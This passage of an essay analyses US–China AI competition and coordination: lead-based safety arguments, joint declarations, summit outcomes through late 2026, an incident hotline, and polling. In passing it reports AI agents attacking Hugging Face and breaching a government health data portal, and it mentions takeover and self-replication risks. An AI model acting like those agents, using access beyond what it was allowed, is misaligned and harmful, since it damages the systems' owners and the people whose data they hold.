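Some people would rather not depend on a treaty. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a large lead can use part of it to work on safety, while one with a rival just behind cannot. A country two years ahead can stop for a year to fix its system and still finish first. It doesn't need to inspect other countries or worry that one will cheat on a treaty and overtake it. Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time and to negotiate from a stronger position.

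At its best, this also solves the weakest-link problem, because if only one developer can build a dangerous system, only that developer has to be careful. Its researchers would also be studying the system they have to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge that results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and that capable AI might do some of the alignment research itself.

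The case for sprinting depends on how much that advantage is worth. Suppose that at a normal pace the leader would reach superintelligence in eight years and its rival six months later. A sprint would get the leader there in four years and the rival in five and a half. The sprint lengthens the lead by a year but gives up four years of earlier research. Let w be the value of a year of safety research on weaker systems, compared with a year of studying the finished system before anyone deploys it. Sprinting provides more useful research only if

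4w + 1.5 > 8w + 0.5,

which means w has to be below 0.25. If Amodei is right that today's models are a rich source of knowledge about alignment, w could easily be higher than that.

A leader could also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. If chip controls delayed the rival by a year while the leader kept its normal pace, the leader would have 8w + 1.5 years' worth of research, more than in either of the other cases. Amodei favours something close to this. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting a large lead over autocracies to provide "breathing room". This is the strongest argument for a safe lead, because it doesn't require the leader to rush.

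A longer lead makes a joint agreement harder to reach. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it makes the leader more careful and the laggard more reckless. The leader might offset this by offering to relax the controls in return for verified restraint, but only if the laggard believed the offer.

The US lead over China may also be shorter than it looks. According to KPBS, Chinese companies' models are by some measures as capable as American ones, and US agencies accuse Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models. Even with a national lead, American companies still compete with each other. If two of them are a month apart, neither can use that lead to stop for a year unless the other stops too. To use a national lead for safety, the government would have to restrain its own companies, which would take many of the inspectors and rules that an international agreement requires.

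## How governments have used and resisted the argument

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious accidents, but they had not agreed to slow AI development. Officials, scientists and company heads had warned of a common danger for more than three years, mostly in statements that committed no one to action.

### Statements of a common danger

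In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signatories could still disagree about how AI might cause extinction or how to prevent it.

In July, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, where China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned against letting the technology become "a runaway wild horse". In November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England.

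| Text | Who endorsed it | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Researchers and company heads | "the risk of extinction from AI" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with many risks "inherently international in nature" |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Venice, September 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" |
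| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians and members of the public | "even potential human extinction" |

The governments' wording is the weakest, because a harm can be catastrophic and international and still fall much harder on some countries than others, as a pandemic would if one state already had a vaccine. The scientists who met in Venice spoke only for themselves, but they came closer to saying that no country could escape. At an earlier meeting in Beijing, they had proposed several "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

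None of these four texts required signatories to agree that catastrophe is worse than defeat, so a government could endorse them all and still see little reason to hold back.

The American government's tone changed after Donald Trump returned to office. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." China signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The Security Council heard the argument again in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned its members that AI could put everyone at risk, in the same week that Xi Jinping was visiting Washington.

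### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reports that the American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese side treated the American worry about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to U.S. controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so loss of control seemed "a bit abstract" to them.

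China's own publications suggest a more mixed view. In September 2024, four months after Geneva, a Chinese national standards committee published a framework for AI safety. It listed the risk that AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and try to "seize control from humans". The Chinese delegates in Geneva would have behaved in much the same way whether they thought this danger remote or thought it unwise to discuss restraint with a country that was restricting China's access to chips.

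In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still analyse radar data and recommend a launch to the officer who decides. The statement is therefore narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, as people sometimes describe it. It also required little of either government, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide. Sullivan nonetheless valued it as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but they showed little interest.

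### Mythos and the hotline

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that officials and companies feared could be used as a cyberweapon to break into banks, hospitals and government databases. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

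Mythos's demonstrated capability seems to have moved the White House further in a few weeks than three years of declarations had. It is less clear that the model convinced anyone of a *shared* danger. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair", and that some thought they might never catch up. If the Chinese government saw Mythos this way, it might have wanted to talk because it feared an accident or because it feared what the Americans would do with their lead.

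Then, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. VOA reports that Australia later accused an agent from OpenAI, an American company, of breaching a government health data portal. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He could not see how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

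Trump and Xi announced their response in Washington in late September. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to begin a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House announced that the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

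The US calls its talks with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue only because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, but Chinese statements continued to call the technology AI. The name is therefore not evidence that the two governments were discussing superintelligence in the sense researchers use.

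Much about the channel was still unsettled. The investor Stephen Wu wanted to know whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the phone. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

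Triolo also thought the channel would need its own technical staff. They could help with LaRoche's problem, which is that an attacker could send the same apology as an unlucky developer. A message that came with logs and the addresses of the computers involved would be harder to fake.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest public account of American aims on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In the prepared text, quoted in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to warn each other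 directly of serious incidents. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), each country would warn the other about incidents involving its own models.

These reasons fall well short of the full argument for coordination. A misunderstanding could start a conflict even if neither side ever lost control of a superintelligence, and a government can want to avoid that conflict while trying as hard as it can to win the AI race. Bessent said as much when he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

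China gives its reasons in more general terms. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Trump-Xi meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

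BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims an agreement on AI guardrails that other reports of the meeting do not support. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes pledges of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This commitment is broader than the Lima accord, which covered only nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer. A human could take part by approving every strike, or by approving a list of targets a month in advance. The commitment also rests on Bessent's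 description. The passage Rediff quotes from the Chinese state news agency is about human control of AI in general and does not mention the military.

| Subject | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning of serious incidents | Agreed in September, with the threshold still under discussion |
| A regular dialogue on risks | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by the United States |
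| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| Slowing or limiting development | Not agreed |
| American chip controls | Tightened on 16 November, over China's objections |

The leaders could also have made a formal joint statement about AI in Shenzhen, but they did not. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration on peace the same day. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) lists the declaration's four points, which cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. The three presidents repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks.

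### American fear of losing the lead

American officials have said openly that their biggest worry about AI is China getting ahead. In June, Bessent called this America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump made the same point after Shenzhen. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he thought the two countries could set up safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins."

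Taken literally, Bessent's remark means that defeat would be as bad as any catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, his enmity, e, would then be 1, the level at which the most dangerous races are predicted. Politicians exaggerate, and an official who defends chip controls has reason to make defeat sound terrible. But nothing Trump or Bessent said in these months suggests that they would accept a Chinese victory to avoid a shared disaster.

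The same officials can want a hotline without contradiction, since a warning about an accident gives away little of their lead. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him "more leeway" to approve the talks. Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that coordination is difficult because the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. Roussel and colleagues' formulas suggest that states find a joint pause hardest to keep when the lead is small, as it is here. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

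Americans also worry that China would use talks to gain time. The Los Angeles Times cites earlier deals on trade and cybersecurity that Washington came to regret. The fear is that China would claim to be the weaker party, win concessions and then catch up. Remler doubts that China's lack of interest in AGI is a deliberate strategy, and thinks China is simply behind.

### Chinese suspicion of safety proposals

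Before the Geneva talks, the Chinese government had stated its main objection in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Chinese officials who hear Americans call for restraint while tightening chip controls can reasonably ask whether safety is the real purpose. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which gave them another reason to ask. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries opposed the new rules.

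Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That fairly describes what Trump said he wanted. Such an arrangement would be bad for China if managing the risks ever came to mean pausing AI development.

Another objection is that the United States is largely responsible for the danger. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races" rather than one, and that China focuses on using AI in manufacturing and other industries. A Chinese official might argue that if only American companies are trying to build a system that could escape control, the United States can remove the danger by stopping them.

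This would be a strong argument if outsiders could be sure it was true. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described the American suspicion that the talk of applications is a "fake out" for a secret AGI programme. China would also find it easy to favour restraint while it lacked the chips to go faster. Xi has repeatedly called for international rules, including in Shanghai in July and again in Shenzhen, but a better test of his government's fears would be whether it limited its own leading companies once they caught up.

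### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

Other critics think governments should not make extinction a priority. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who study the social effects of AI, replied to an open letter that called for a six-month pause. They argued that AI's harms are "real and present" and come from the choices of people and companies. A biased hiring program, for example, can deny an applicant a job today. If newspapers and ministers focus on a rogue superintelligence, the company that sold the program may escape attention.

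Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their analysis plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried about each kind of harm.

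The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. With so many participants, the experiments should have picked up any sizeable distraction effect.

This is good evidence that frightening headlines do not displace people's other worries, at least straight away. It is weaker evidence about governments. Someone answering a survey can worry about everything at once, while a minister has limited staff and parliamentary time. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias. But the European Union's AI Act covers both discriminatory hiring software and the "systemic risks" of the most capable models, so legislators can deal with the two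 together.

The US–China channel could also serve both purposes. If Chan is right about the threshold, the channel is more likely to be used first to warn that a hospital's computers have stopped working than to warn about a superintelligence. That warning would benefit patients regardless of their views on extinction risk.

### What the public wants

Most Americans seem to agree with the general warning. In a 2023 survey of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, about six in ten agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and about a quarter disagreed.

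Polls about limits on AI development get similar answers. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought nobody should develop "superhuman" AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The Institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and "until proven safe" is an easy condition to agree to.

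In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed American voters arguments for and against a new international agency that would set standards for large AI projects and inspect them. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured creating the agency.

None of these questions mentioned what people might have to give up. A voter can support international inspectors and also want the United States to stay ahead of China, just as Trump wants both safeguards and victory. If half of the 64 percent would support a pause only if China joined, support for the United States pausing alone would be 32 percent, while support for a joint pause would still be 64 percent. The polls are therefore better evidence that an American president could win voters' support for an agreement than that voters would push for one, especially since people worry less about extinction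 than about more immediate problems.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. People who hold that view may still support limits on superintelligence. But Chinese leaders are probably under less public pressure to slow AI development than American leaders, and they do not have to win competitive elections.
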